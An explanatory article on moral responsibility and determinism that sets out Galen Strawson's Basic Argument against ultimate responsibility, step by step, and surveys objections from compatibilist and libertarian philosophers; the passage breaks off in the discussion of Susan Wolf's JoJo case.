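# Moral responsibility, determinism and the Basic Argument

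## The question and the possible answers

To call someone morally responsible for an act is, roughly, to say that praise or blame for it can be fitting. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether praise or blame could be fitting if the past and the laws of nature settled everything that anyone does. Compatibilists think it could, and incompatibilists think it could not. Galen Strawson argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody can be responsible in the deepest sense, whether or not the past settles the future. His Basic Argument is that people act as they do because of the way they are, and nobody can be ultimately responsible for the way they are.

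Strawson illustrates the kind of choice at issue with a small example. You set off for a shop on the evening of a national holiday to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note. On the steps someone is shaking an Oxfam collection tin. You stop, and it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you and that you will be responsible for it. Strawson adds that this sense of freedom survives even in someone who believes that the outcome is already settled or who accepts the Basic Argument. He takes moments like this to be the source of our belief in responsibility, though they do not settle whether the belief is true.

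Suppose you walk past the charity tin and buy the cake. What would have to be true for you to deserve blame? One possible answer is that you must have been able to give the money instead. Another is that the choice must have started with you and not with something outside you. A less demanding answer is that you could see the reasons for giving and could act on them. A much more demanding one is that you must be responsible for being a person who would rather have cake. Most of the disagreement in this field is about which of these conditions responsibility requires.

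### What determinism is, and what it is not

Determinism is the thesis that the past together with the laws of nature allows only one future. Indeterminism is its denial, the thesis that at some moment they allow more than one. Peter van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes deterministic worlds from deterministic sets of laws, a distinction he admits he has sometimes blurred. A world is deterministic if it is the only possible world with its past and its laws, and a set of laws is deterministic if every world with those laws is deterministic.

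A world can be deterministic even if its laws are not. Suppose the laws fix everything except when one rare kind of atom decays. These laws are not deterministic, because they leave several futures open in any world that contains such an atom. But suppose a world with the same laws has a past that contains no such atom and rules out any from ever forming. Only one future is possible there, so that world is deterministic. The question about the cake is whether the evening could have gone more than one way, given the laws and everything that had happened, so it is a question about the world rather than the laws alone.

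"Everything that had happened" has to include more than the state of the street, or even of the solar system, because light from a distant star might catch your eye and delay you. This breadth also makes the thesis troubling. Explaining your purchase by your hunger and your fondness for cake sounds like listing your reasons. It is more troubling if the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that you buy the cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* draws this contrast using the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer during a football game.

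Determinism is different from fatalism, the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what we do. Determinism does not imply this, because your hesitation on the steps is one of the events through which the past leads to the outcome. Some fatalists argue that if it is already true that you will buy the cake, then you must buy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers almost universally reject this inference, since a truth about what you will do does not remove your ability to do something else. An argument that determinism removes that ability therefore needs a further premise about the past and the laws of nature.

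Determinism is also distinct from predictability. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. This image conflates the two ideas. Later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours could do the computation, and studies of chaos showed that tiny differences in starting conditions can prevent prediction even for small systems. Neither result counts against determinism, because the laws could fix a future that nobody is able to work out. Parts of an indeterministic world might also be easy to predict.

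Determinism differs from the thesis that every event has a cause, although older writers often treated the two as equivalent. A cause may make its effect likely without guaranteeing it, so every event could have a cause even if the future were open.

The confusion that matters most for responsibility is between determinism and compulsion. Following David Hume, the leading logical positivist Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that "a man is free if he does not act under compulsion". His examples of compulsion were chains, locked doors and a gun to the head, and nothing like that makes you walk past the Oxfam tin. If determinism is true, the past settles that you buy the cake, partly by settling that you want to. Schlick was right that this differs from being forced, but it does not follow that you deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that people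 whose desires come from brainwashing or indoctrination also do what they want, and we may well doubt that they are responsible.

### Which kind of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several everyday uses that are not in dispute. Van Inwagen compares saying that a father is responsible for his daughter's education with saying that he is responsible for her *poor* education. The first means that he has a duty, and the second means that he is to blame. Only the second use is at issue here. Being to blame for something is also different from causing it. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it.

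Some kinds of praise and blame are much easier to defend than others. A friend might reproach you for walking past the charity tin in the hope that you will give next time. This kind of blame looks forward to its effects. She might ask why you did it and whether you think it was right, and expect an answer. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility answerability. Or she might conclude that the act shows what you care about, in which case the responsibility is called attributability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds "take-charge" responsibility, which a person takes on by, for example, agreeing to organise a conference. Someone who denies that anybody deserves blame can accept all of these.

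The dispute is about basic desert, which Derk Pereboom defines in *Free Will*. On his definition, you are responsible for a wrong act in this sense if the act is yours in such a way that, provided you were sensitive to its being wrong, you would deserve blame or punishment that you would experience as painful or harmful. The same holds for an exemplary act, with praise or reward that you would experience as pleasant or beneficial. The desert is *basic* if you deserve this just for having done the act with that sensitivity, and not because blaming you has good consequences or because people would agree to a rule that allows it.

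Some theorists still say that wrongdoers deserve blame or punishment, but not in the basic sense. John Rawls described a two-level system in which judges and juries look only at what the offender did, while the system itself is justified by its good effects. Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas defend similar views of blame in general. Pereboom separates the two kinds of desert with a case derived from Immanuel Kant. A man on an isolated island murders everyone else there, and his hatred is too deep for him ever to reform. Punishing him would not protect or improve anyone, and no society is left whose rules it could uphold. Many people still feel that he deserves severe punishment, and if they are right, he deserves it in the basic sense.

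Galen Strawson illustrates what he calls "true" or "ultimate" responsibility with a more extreme case. If we have it, then it at least makes sense to say that some people could justly be sent to hell for ever for what they did, and others to heaven. You don't have to believe in hell to understand the idea, and Strawson notes that many atheists have believed in this sort of responsibility. Ultimate responsibility would make punishment or reward just without any practical justification, which brings it very close to basic desert. But the two definitions differ. Someone could hold that you deserve a pang of guilt over the cake, simply for what you did, and still find the idea of deserving hell absurd. One of the main disputes between Strawson and his critics is whether basic desert requires everything that ultimate responsibility requires.

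### Free will and two meanings of "compatibilism"

Most of the literature approaches these questions through free will, but the phrase causes trouble. Pereboom distinguishes four senses of it: the ability either to act or to refrain, the ability to act without being determined by causes beyond one's control, the ability to act for reasons, and whatever control moral responsibility requires. Van Inwagen would rather drop the phrase. He recalls that philosophers in the 1960s used it as shorthand for being able to do otherwise, and that the trouble began when later writers mistook the shorthand for a theory and tried to correct it.

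"Compatibilism" is ambiguous too. Traditionally it is the view that free will is compatible with determinism, but many recent authors, Pereboom among them, use it for the view that moral responsibility, or the freedom that responsibility requires, is compatible with determinism. Van Inwagen counts the corresponding use of "incompatibilism" as part of the "rot" in the vocabulary. One view could be true and the other false. John Martin Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, argues that responsibility does not require the freedom to do otherwise, so responsibility could be compatible with determinism even if that freedom is not. The question of what you deserve on the steps of the cake shop is about responsibility, so the second sense is the relevant one. In that sense, compatibilism is the view that people could be morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilism is the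 view that determinism, if true, rules responsibility out.

Compatibilists defend their view in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) identifies two threats they have to answer. First, if only one future was possible, it seems that you could not have given the money. Second, if conditions sufficient for your choice existed before you were born, it seems that you were not its ultimate source. Some compatibilists reply to the first threat that you were able to give the money, in the sense of "able" that matters. Others, like Fischer, reply that responsibility does not require that ability. Hardly any claim that a person in a deterministic world is the ultimate source of what they do. Compatibilists usually reply to the second threat that responsibility does not require this.

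### The positions

Incompatibilists, who think determinism would rule out moral responsibility, used to come in two kinds. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that people are sometimes free and responsible, so determinism is false. Hard determinists hold that determinism is true, so nobody is responsible. Baron d'Holbach gave a classic statement of hard determinism in 1770, when Newtonian physics was dominant. The view has few defenders now, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics has cast doubt on universal determinism.

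Present-day sceptics mostly defend views that do not depend on whether determinism is true. Pereboom defends hard incompatibilism, the view that determinism would rule out basic desert and that the indeterminism we might plausibly have would not restore it. He allows that indeterminism would be enough if it took the form of agent causation, in which a person, and not merely the events inside that person, starts a new chain of causes. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Living Without Free Will*, he finds the empirical evidence strongly against agent causation and concludes that we are probably not responsible for anything. Impossibilism, the conclusion of the Basic Argument, is the stronger view that ultimate responsibility is impossible whatever the world is like.

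| Position | If determinism is true | If determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | People can be responsible | People can usually still be responsible, so long as chance does not disrupt their control |
| Libertarianism | Nobody is responsible | People are sometimes responsible, and this is our situation |
| Hard determinism | Nobody is responsible, and this is our situation | Responsibility would be possible, given the right kind of indeterminism |
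| Hard incompatibilism | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible, unless agent causation exists, which is unlikely |
| Impossibilism | Nobody is ultimately responsible | Nobody is ultimately responsible |

The right-hand entry for compatibilism gives the typical view, but some philosophers have thought that responsibility requires determinism. Compatibilism is only the claim that people could be responsible even if determinism is true. A compatibilist may suspend judgment on whether determinism is true, and may even think that, for some unrelated reason, nobody is responsible.

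Impossibilism has its own row because a simple definition of incompatibilism would include it. If nobody is responsible in any possible world, then trivially nobody is responsible in any deterministic one. But impossibilists do not think that determinism is what rules out responsibility, so some philosophers, though not all, treat impossibilism as a third option alongside the two traditional ones.

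The last row also differs from the others because it concerns ultimate responsibility. According to Galen Strawson, many compatibilists readily admit that nobody has ultimate responsibility, and think this is a good reason to stop discussing it. He replies that it is what most people have in mind when they think about responsibility and justice. If he is wrong about that, impossibilism could be true without undermining most ordinary blame.

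### Two ways for determinism not to matter

Libertarians and hard determinists both assume that whether we are responsible depends on whether determinism is true. According to the independence claim, it does not. This claim has two opposite forms. In one, people are responsible for much of what they do whether or not determinism is true, and in the other, nobody is responsible for anything in either case. *Freedom and Resentment* (P. F. Strawson 1962), a lecture by Galen Strawson's father, touches on both forms.

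The elder Strawson is the usual source for the first form, which he based on the role of resentment and gratitude in ordinary life. He attributed the second to the "genuine moral sceptic", who holds that the idea of moral responsibility is confused, and he remarked that this opinion was voiced less often. His son Galen became its best-known defender. The father's position was less simple than his reputation suggests. In 1962 he counted himself among those who do not know what the thesis of determinism is. Benjamin De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* shows that he later gave up one of his arguments against the relevance of determinism and came to hold that responsibility does require the ability to do otherwise.

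Fischer states the first form most directly. He writes that our standing as responsible agents should not "hang on a thread", meaning that it should not depend on whether the laws of nature give their outcomes probabilities of 99 per cent or 100 per cent. He calls this a desideratum, something a good theory of responsibility ought to deliver, and denies that it is evidence that any such theory is true.

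The idea attracts some incompatibilists as well. In *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians*, Helen Steward (2025) asks whether we ought to stop holding one another responsible if physicists established determinism beyond reasonable doubt. Steward, herself a libertarian, argues that a libertarian can consistently answer no, by treating the discovery as a reason to give up incompatibilism rather than the practice of holding people responsible. Van Inwagen took the same line in 1983, when he wrote that if science gave us compelling reasons to believe in determinism, that would be the time to become a compatibilist. Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping".

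The two forms of the independence claim contradict each other only if "responsible" means the same in both. Fischer could be right that people are answerable for what they do, and are fit objects of gratitude and resentment, whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. Galen Strawson could also be right that nobody is ultimately responsible. They disagree about basic desert, specifically about whether you can deserve blame for walking past the tin if you did not make yourself the kind of person who would.

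Philosophers and scientists have addressed these questions with evidence from deductive arguments, the ordinary practice of blaming and excusing, and thought experiments about manipulated agents and undetermined choices. They have also used controlled experiments and surveys on what people believe, and physics, which bears on whether determinism is true.

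## The Basic Argument, step by step

Strawson gives several versions of his argument, the shortest of which has three steps. Nothing can be *causa sui*, the cause of itself. To be truly morally responsible for what you do, you would have to be the cause of yourself, at least in certain crucial mental respects. So nobody can be truly morally responsible for anything. Few people dispute the first step, so the longer versions mostly explain why responsibility would require being the cause of yourself.

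Strawson quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, who in 1886 called the *causa sui* (cause of itself) "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". Nietzsche was mocking people who want to bear the whole responsibility for their acts and relieve God, the world, their ancestors, chance and society of any share in it. He compared them to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Because Nietzsche includes chance, his criticism applies even if the world is not deterministic.

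The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Spinoza, d'Holbach and Arthur Schopenhauer among the early sceptics about responsibility. In *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, Tamler Sommers quotes Schopenhauer's saying that a man can do what he wants but cannot determine what he wants. Strawson agrees that this idea is at the core of his argument, and adds that Hobbes and Locke had it too. Strawson first set out the regress in *Freedom and Belief* (1986), though he devoted most of that book to explaining why we still believe in free will and responsibility despite it. He says there is nothing new in his 1994 paper.

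### The regress, applied to one choice

The fullest version of the argument in Strawson's 1994 paper has ten steps. Suppose you walked past the charity tin and bought the cake because your friends would enjoy it. The details of your past are invented to fit his steps.

1. The acts that matter here are those you do for a reason, as opposed to reflexes and mindless habits. You had a reason, which was your friends' pleasure.
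2. What you do for a reason is a function of how you are mentally. Your height, your strength and where you are standing play a part too, but they are not what counts for moral responsibility. You bought the cake because you put your friends before strangers.
3. So to be truly responsible for buying it, you must be truly responsible for how you are mentally, at least in some respects. Here, you must be responsible for putting your friends first.
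4. To be truly responsible for that, you must have brought it about. It is not enough that you somehow caused it. You must have chosen it consciously and explicitly, and succeeded. Suppose you did: at twenty you noticed that you gave to every collector and neglected your friends, so you set out to change, and it worked.
5. You could not have made that choice without principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals. Yours was the conviction that loyalty matters more than general kindness.
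6. So to be truly responsible for putting your friends first, you must be truly responsible for holding P1.
7. For that, you must have chosen P1 in the same conscious and reasoned way. Suppose you did this too, at sixteen.
8. Then you must already have had principles P2 in the light of which you chose P1. Perhaps you wanted to be like your grandmother, who never let a friend down.
9. The same question arises about P2, and so on. True self-determination would require you to complete an infinite series of choices of principles.
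10. So true moral responsibility is impossible, because it requires true self-determination.

Hardly anyone has revised their values as deliberately as in this story about your past, and Strawson accepts that we do not ordinarily think we have. He grants the story for the sake of argument, but it does not help show that you are morally responsible.

Two rules produce the regress. If you are ultimately responsible for something you did for a reason, you must be ultimately responsible for the mental make-up that explains it. And if you are ultimately responsible for some part of your make-up, you must have chosen it for a reason, and you must be ultimately responsible for that choice. But choosing is also something you do for a reason, so the rules apply again. Writing R for ultimate responsibility and an arrow for "requires", the chain is:

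R(buying the cake) → R(putting friends first) → R(choosing to put friends first) → R(P1) → R(choosing P1) → R(P2) → …

Each choice in the chain comes earlier than the make-up it produced. Since your life had a beginning, the chain eventually reaches something about you that you did not choose. You are not ultimately responsible for that, so you are not ultimately responsible for anything that depends on it, including buying the cake. Strawson explains in a footnote that nobody can complete the series because an infinite series would need both a beginning and an end. The fact that lives begin is enough for the argument, and he relies on it later in the paper.

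Strawson's encyclopedia article on free will, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, considers whether the first choice could have been made without any principles. Someone with no mental nature would have no intentions or preferences, so even if they changed, they could not be responsible for the result. The article also mentions a less strenuous way of making yourself, in which you look over your character, have the power to change it, and decide to keep it. But you would be approving of your character in the light of values you already had, which raises the question of whether you are responsible for those values.

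### Heredity, upbringing and attempts to change

Strawson admits that the regress may seem contrived, and gives a version that is closer to how people ordinarily talk. At first you are the way you are because of heredity and early experience, and you are not responsible for either. Later you may try to change. But which changes you attempt, how you go about them and how far you succeed will depend on how heredity and experience have already shaped you. Some changes become possible only after you have made others, but these later changes also depend on heredity and earlier experience. If you brought your character with you from a previous life, the same question arises about that life.

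Strawson says that people can still change in certain respects, though North Americans tend to exaggerate how much. In the interview with Sommers, he discusses someone lazy and unfit who wants to acquire a love of exercise. Such a person can exercise every day and may come to enjoy it, or even get addicted. But where did the desire to love exercise come from? Perhaps it was simply there, like most tastes in food or music. Or perhaps it came from an earlier desire, though Strawson finds that hard to imagine, and then the same question arises about the earlier one.

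The most detailed passage on self-change in the 1994 paper is part of a reply to the libertarian Robert Kane. Strawson uses "S-procedures" for deliberate attempts to shape your own character, and "C-features" for the features of character that lead you to make those attempts in the way you do. Suppose that at thirty you take up volunteering to make yourself more generous, because of C-features you have at that age. Some of those may result from an S-procedure you carried out at twenty, which you carried out because of the C-features you had then. The series is not infinite, because going back you reach the first S-procedure of your life. You undertook it, in the particular way you did, because of genetic or environmental influences for which you were not responsible.

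In *Luck swallows everything* (1998), an essay for general readers in Times Higher Education, Strawson considers the natural reply that effort makes the difference, since people who struggle for years to become better have earned the result. He answers that such people are lucky to have a character that disposes them to make the effort, and that people without that character are unlucky. The effort is real and may do a great deal of good, but on his view it too must be explained by how you already were.

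### Does any premise depend on determinism?

In *The Bounds of Freedom*, a later handbook chapter, Strawson calls the issue of determinism "completely irrelevant" because his point is a priori, meaning you can see that it is true without investigating the world. He tells Sommers that you can do this lying on your couch.

| Premise | What it rests on | If some choices are undetermined |
|---|---|---|
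| You act as you do because of the way you are | What it is to act for a reason | Still true, but the way you are may not explain everything about the act |
| Ultimate responsibility for an act requires ultimate responsibility for the make-up behind it | What ultimate responsibility demands | No change |
| Ultimate responsibility for your make-up requires having chosen it | What ultimate responsibility demands | No change; you did not choose a trait that came to you by chance |
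| Choosing your make-up requires principles you already have | What it is to choose for a reason | No change |
| Nobody has an endless series of earlier choices behind them | The fact that lives begin | No change; an open future does not lengthen the past |
| Chance adds no responsibility | The fact that you do not control chance | The argument now needs this premise; if determinism is true, it does not |

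The premises about what ultimate responsibility demands may be false, and many philosophers reject the self-creation requirement. But if these premises are false, determinism would not make them true. So determinism could matter to the argument only through the opening premise and the premise about chance.

When Strawson restates the argument in conversational terms, he offers two versions of the opening premise. The first is that you do what you do because of the way you are. The second, which seems to assume determinism, is that what you intentionally do "flows necessarily from how you are", given the circumstances you believe you are in. If so, with exactly the thoughts and feelings you had on the steps of the shop, you could not have chosen to give the money. This is determinism about deliberate action, which a libertarian would reject at once. It is narrower than determinism in general,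 because it leaves open whether, say, atoms decay by chance. It is also more demanding in one way, because determinism allows anything in the past to help settle what you do, while this version requires your mental make-up and your view of the situation to settle it by themselves.

The argument does not need the phrase. Strawson offers it as an alternative, and he uses the plain "because" when he sets out the whole argument later in the same paper, as well as in the 1998 essay, the interview and the handbook chapter. Still, he kept the phrase when he reprinted the paper in 2008, judging by the Polish translation of that reprint, *O niemożliwości całkowitej odpowiedzialności moralnej* (Strawson 2017).

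Other phrases in the 1994 paper also suggest determinism. Strawson says that what you do is a "function" of your mental state, that heredity and experience "determine" your attempts to change, and, in replying to compatibilists, that people act "entirely" because of the way they are. None of these claims is strictly true if some choices are undetermined. Strawson addresses this in the version of the argument about heredity, where he allows that some changes in a person may be due to random factors.

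The plain "because" leaves a gap. Suppose your pity for the hungry and your fondness for your friends were evenly matched, and an undetermined event in your brain led you to buy the cake. You still acted because of the way you are, in the sense that you acted from fondness for your friends. But you could have been exactly the same and given the money. The way you are does not explain why you bought the cake instead of giving the money, so a libertarian can look for your responsibility in that gap.

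Strawson argues that it is absurd to suppose that random factors can "in themselves" make you responsible for how you are, since by hypothesis you are in no way responsible for them. He says the same of particular decisions. Whatever we do, he argues, we do because of random or non-random influences for which we are not responsible, or because of influences for which we are "proximally" but not ultimately responsible. You are proximally responsible for putting your friends first, for instance, if you deliberately made yourself do it. In the example, your fondness and the event that tipped the balance produced the choice, and you are not ultimately responsible for either.

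Strawson sometimes states the step about chance too broadly. Big Think's *Free Will Is the Wrong Question*, a short piece on his views, quotes him as saying that you obviously cannot be responsible for the effects of any random factors. But in the everyday sense of "responsible", people can be responsible for such effects. If you throw a stone at a window and pure chance determines whether it hits, you are to blame when the window breaks. You are to blame because you threw the stone, though, and chance adds nothing to your blame. The example is therefore consistent with the narrower claim that chance contributes no responsibility of its own, which is all the Basic Argument needs.

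If determinism is false, the argument depends largely on the claim that undetermined factors cannot help make you morally responsible. Strawson says little to support this claim beyond calling the alternative absurd. Kane disputes it. He holds that when you are torn between duty and desire, an undetermined effort of will can be what makes the outcome yours. Strawson replies that you would merely be lucky if it turned out well.

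Strawson (2026) still holds in *Freedom and Commitment* that radical self-origination plainly cannot take place in a deterministic order of things, and that it seems clear it cannot take place in any other order either.

### A self that stands apart from character

Some people accept that you are not responsible for your character but deny that your character makes your decisions. They think a self considers the inclinations your character gives you and then decides. In Leibniz's terms, your character inclines you without necessitating you. Your desires pull you towards the cake and your conscience towards the charity tin, but you, the self, are distinct from both and make the choice. Strawson thinks how choosing feels gives this view some support, and he cites the philosopher C. A. Campbell as a defender.

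Strawson asks why the self decides as it does. He argues that it decides because of the way it is, or partly or wholly because of chance. If it decides because of the way it is, it must be responsible for its own nature to be ultimately responsible for the decision, and the regress begins again. Chance does not make it ultimately responsible either. On his view, this picture of the self only adds another layer to the description of how people decide.

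This reply is decisive only if those two options are the only ones. A defender of agent causation would propose a third, in which the person settles the matter and neither their nature nor chance explains why they decided one way rather than another. The defender can agree that the self has a nature but deny that its nature accounts for the decision. Strawson calls it a "necessary truth" that the self decides as it does because of the way it is, but he does not argue for this separately. Pereboom cannot accept this claim, since he allows that agent causation would be enough for basic desert.

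Strawson gives a similar answer to those who think that being fully aware of a choice is enough to make you responsible for it, whatever made you who you are. When you deliberate, you end up acting on certain reasons, and your mental nature determines which reasons weigh most with you.

### What the argument denies and what it leaves alone

The conclusion concerns only ultimate responsibility, the heaven-and-hell kind that would make punishment and reward fair without any practical justification. *The Bounds of Freedom* adds that they would need no appeal to distributive justice either. The 1998 essay adds that they would need no aesthetic justification, such as the thought that a story is more satisfying if the villain suffers.

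The clause about distributive justice covers a special case. If someone knowingly creates a burden that somebody must bear, it may be fair to give it to that person rather than to a bystander. This is a fair way to distribute the burden, but it does not follow that the burden is a fair punishment.

Strawson thinks there is a point in denying that people have ultimate responsibility, even though it is impossible. He compares it with a round square. We know there cannot be a round square because we know what one would be. In the same way, he thinks, people understand what ultimate responsibility would be and can therefore come to see that nobody has it.

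Strawson writes that it is exactly as just to punish or reward people for what they do as for the natural colour of their hair. In *The Bounds of Freedom* he also sets out the premise that to deserve praise or blame truly and without qualification, you must be ultimately responsible. If that is right, the argument rules out basic desert too. When Sommers asks him whether we should then see Hitler as we see the Lisbon earthquake, Strawson answers, "In the end, and in a sense: yes", and admits that he cannot live by this from day to day.

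Strawson still accepts that people are free, in an important sense, when nothing constrains them and they can do what they want or think best. Even the pilot of a hijacked plane who calmly obeys the hijackers chooses to do so, and acts responsibly. Strawson tells Sommers that the two of them and millions of others are thoroughly responsible people in a weaker, everyday sense. He thinks that punishment can still be useful and that many institutions of punishment and reward are practically indispensable. He also does not expect feelings to disappear. If someone killed one of his children, he says, he would probably want revenge, although he thinks that this would fade and only the grief would last.

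### Strawson's reply to compatibilists

Compatibilists typically say that you are responsible for an act as long as nothing like a threat, an obsession or a post-hypnotic command caused it, even if factors outside your control wholly determined your character. Strawson agrees that responsibility in this sense does not require self-creation, but he objects that it could not make punishment ultimately just. If you act as you do because of the way you are, and you are in no way ultimately responsible for the way you are, he does not see how anyone could justly punish you for what you do.

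Strawson also has to show that people care about the kind of moral responsibility he denies. He cites several people who accepted that it requires us to be responsible for our own characters and concluded that we are. Kant held that people must have made themselves good or evil by their own free choice, since otherwise they would be neither. Jean-Paul Sartre and the historian E. H. Carr wrote in similar terms, and John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that each of us chooses, while growing up, whether to be good or bad. Strawson adds that the Basic Argument has convinced almost all of his students, with only two rejecting it in fifteen years, both religious.

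This is weak evidence about what most people believe, since the writers were picked because they agree about the requirement, and the students heard the argument from its leading defender. But it does show that Strawson did not invent the demand for self-creation to defeat his opponents, because Kant and the others endorsed it while believing firmly in responsibility.

In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson imagines a compatibilist who grants that nobody is ultimately responsible but says that punishment can still be just, without qualification. On this view, being justly punishable only means being a normal, self-conscious adult who was not acting under compulsion. The compatibilist complains that adding "ultimately" to "just" is the same trick as adding it to "responsible". Strawson disagrees and adds, "We may have reached the end of argument."

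## Must we be responsible for how we are? Objections to the Basic Argument

Anyone who thinks that people sometimes deserve blame has to find a fault in the Basic Argument, and this applies to compatibilists and libertarians alike. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, makes the search easier by reducing the argument to four premises, which come to this:

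1. When you act intentionally, your reasons explain what you do, and your reasons are part of your mental make-up.
2. You are truly responsible for the act only if you are truly responsible for the parts of your make-up that explain it. You are truly responsible for those parts only if you produced them, intentionally and successfully, by an earlier act for which you are truly responsible.
3. So you are truly responsible for the act only if you have performed infinitely many earlier free acts.
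4. No finite being can have done that.

Hardly any philosopher denies that we act for reasons, and nobody has an infinite past. The claim about infinitely many acts follows from applying the self-creation requirement to each earlier act in turn. So critics have to reject the self-creation requirement, the second item on the list.

In this version the requirement also covers cases of chance, which Strawson handles with a separate claim. Even if an undetermined event in your brain tipped you towards the cake, you are not responsible for the fondness for your friends that helps to explain the purchase, so by the requirement you are not responsible for the purchase. It also rules out responsibility through agent causation, so Pereboom has to reject the requirement as well, although he is a sceptic himself.

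Hartman leaves out heaven and hell and takes the Basic Argument to be about basic desert, since Strawson calls the definition without hell "equally effective". This makes the requirement that we be responsible for how we are look less plausible, because it is hard to see why you would have to make yourself from nothing just to deserve a pang of guilt.

### What common sense supports

Strawson's evidence for the requirement is that it lies "semi-dormant in common thought". According to Hartman, Randolph Clarke in 2005 and Fischer in 2006 both objected that this is an assertion, not an argument. Strawson does name people who he says accept the requirement, but two of his examples are doubtful. Robert Kane denies that every free act has to trace back to an earlier one, and scholars disagree about whether Kant accepted the requirement.

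Hartman uses the debate about moral luck to argue that ordinary thinking about responsibility contains conflicting ideas. "Luck" here means anything outside a person's control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams started the modern debate with cases in which luck seems to affect how much praise or blame someone deserves. Two drivers are equally reckless, but a pedestrian is in the path of only one of them. Two judges would both take a bribe, but only one is offered one. Two citizens pass a beggar, and one stops to help because of a good upbringing that the other never had.

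Most of us blame the driver who kills someone more than the driver who gets home safely, and the judge who takes a bribe more than the judge who would have taken one if offered. But when we think in general terms, it seems that things outside people's control cannot affect what they deserve, so the two people in each pair deserve the same. Nagel could not give up either way of thinking, and he left the problem as a paradox.

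The two citizens matter most for the Basic Argument, because neither chose the traits their upbringing gave them. If the one who stops deserves praise, people can deserve praise for acts that come from unchosen traits, and the self-creation requirement is false. If the two deserve the same, the requirement looks right. Ordinary thought supports both verdicts, so Hartman concludes that it gives us no overall reason to accept the requirement. He also takes up a question from Susan Hurley's (2000) *Is Responsibility Essentially Impossible?* If intuitions conflict about whether responsibility has to go all the way back, why should the impossibility of going all the way back count against responsibility, rather than in favour of a view on which it doesn't have to?

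This undermines Strawson's case without showing that the requirement is false, and a sceptic can also question the examples. When we praise the citizen who stops, we may mean only that she is kind. This is a judgement of attributability, and Strawson never denies that some people are kind and others cruel. The example counts against him only if we think she deserves praise in the basic sense, and most people have probably never asked themselves which sense they mean.

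Another worry is that judgements like these assume compatibilism, which Strawson rejects for the kind of responsibility he has in mind. Hartman replies that a good upbringing contributes to the citizen's act without being sufficient for it, whereas determinism would make factors outside her control sufficient. An incompatibilist can therefore consistently hold that luck in upbringing does not rule out responsibility but determinism does.

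### How much control does responsibility require?

The sensible principle that people are responsible only for what is within their control is easily confused with a much stronger one, that nothing outside your control can affect what you are responsible for. Under the stronger principle, responsibility would require what Fischer (2006) calls total control. On his definition, quoted by Hartman, you have total control over an act only if you control every factor that contributes causally to it and without which it would not happen. To have total control over buying the cake, you would need control over whether a meteorite destroyed the earth that afternoon and whether the sun went out. Even philosophers who think that luck makes no difference to what people deserve, such as Neil Levy and Michael Zimmerman, agree that this is too much to require.

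Michael Istvan explained in 2011 why this does not refute Strawson. The Basic Argument requires you to be responsible only for the part of your mental make-up that explains the act, and the sun is not part of it. Hartman accepts this point, which also applies to a later argument of Hurley's. According to Mark Rigstad's review of her 2003 book *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, she rejects a "regression requirement", on which you must have chosen or controlled the actual causes of what you do. Nobody could meet this requirement, because those causes go back to before your birth, but it is much broader than Strawson's.

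Hartman thinks the sensible principle supports only part of the self-creation requirement. If people are responsible only for what they control, it is plausible that you are responsible for putting your friends first only if you did something to become that way, or could have changed and chose not to. But it does not follow that you are responsible for buying the cake only if you are responsible for putting your friends first. That would follow only if controlling an act required just as much control over the traits behind it, and in ordinary life we don't think it does. A pianist controls what she plays even if she had no say in having a good ear. Strawson would grant her this sort of control, but he doubts whether it is enough for her to deserve anything in the basic sense, and the sensible principle does not settle that.

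Hartman also objects that the requirement is too demanding to be part of common sense. To meet it, you would have to have consciously chosen the beliefs and desires that explain your act, and there are good reasons to think that we cannot choose these. Even if we could, our lives would be too short for the series of choices. An endless life would not help either, because responsibility would not enter the series at any point. Strawson accepts this, and thinks that not even God could be ultimately responsible for his own motives.

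Only an act of pure self-origination could start the series. But the act would have to make the person responsible for what he is, and it would count only if he were already responsible for what he is, which is a contradiction. Hartman suggests that an open-minded person who began by thinking that we must in some sense make ourselves would realise at this point that she had meant something weaker. He concludes that the requirement is either false of the responsibility we take ourselves to have, or true of a kind of responsibility that nobody ever believed in.

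But the contradiction does not show that common sense lacks the requirement, because people can want something impossible without realising it. For centuries mathematicians really did try to square the circle with ruler and compasses, although it cannot be done. Michael McKenna suggests that common sense contains several concepts of responsibility, possibly including Strawson's, and that philosophers should be guided by the coherent ones. If he is right, the Basic Argument takes away something that people believed in, but it leaves them with other concepts of responsibility.

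### Bad upbringings and ordinary ones

Hartman explains why so many people find such an extreme requirement attractive, starting with the examples that come to mind when we think about traits people didn't choose. The best known is Susan Wolf's case of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo gets a special education, follows his father through his daily routine, and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, to death or to the torture chamber on a whim. Wolf doubts that he is responsible. Surveys by David Faraci and David Shoemaker suggest that most people think his upbringing reduces his blame without removing it, but Hartman's explanation requires only a reduction.

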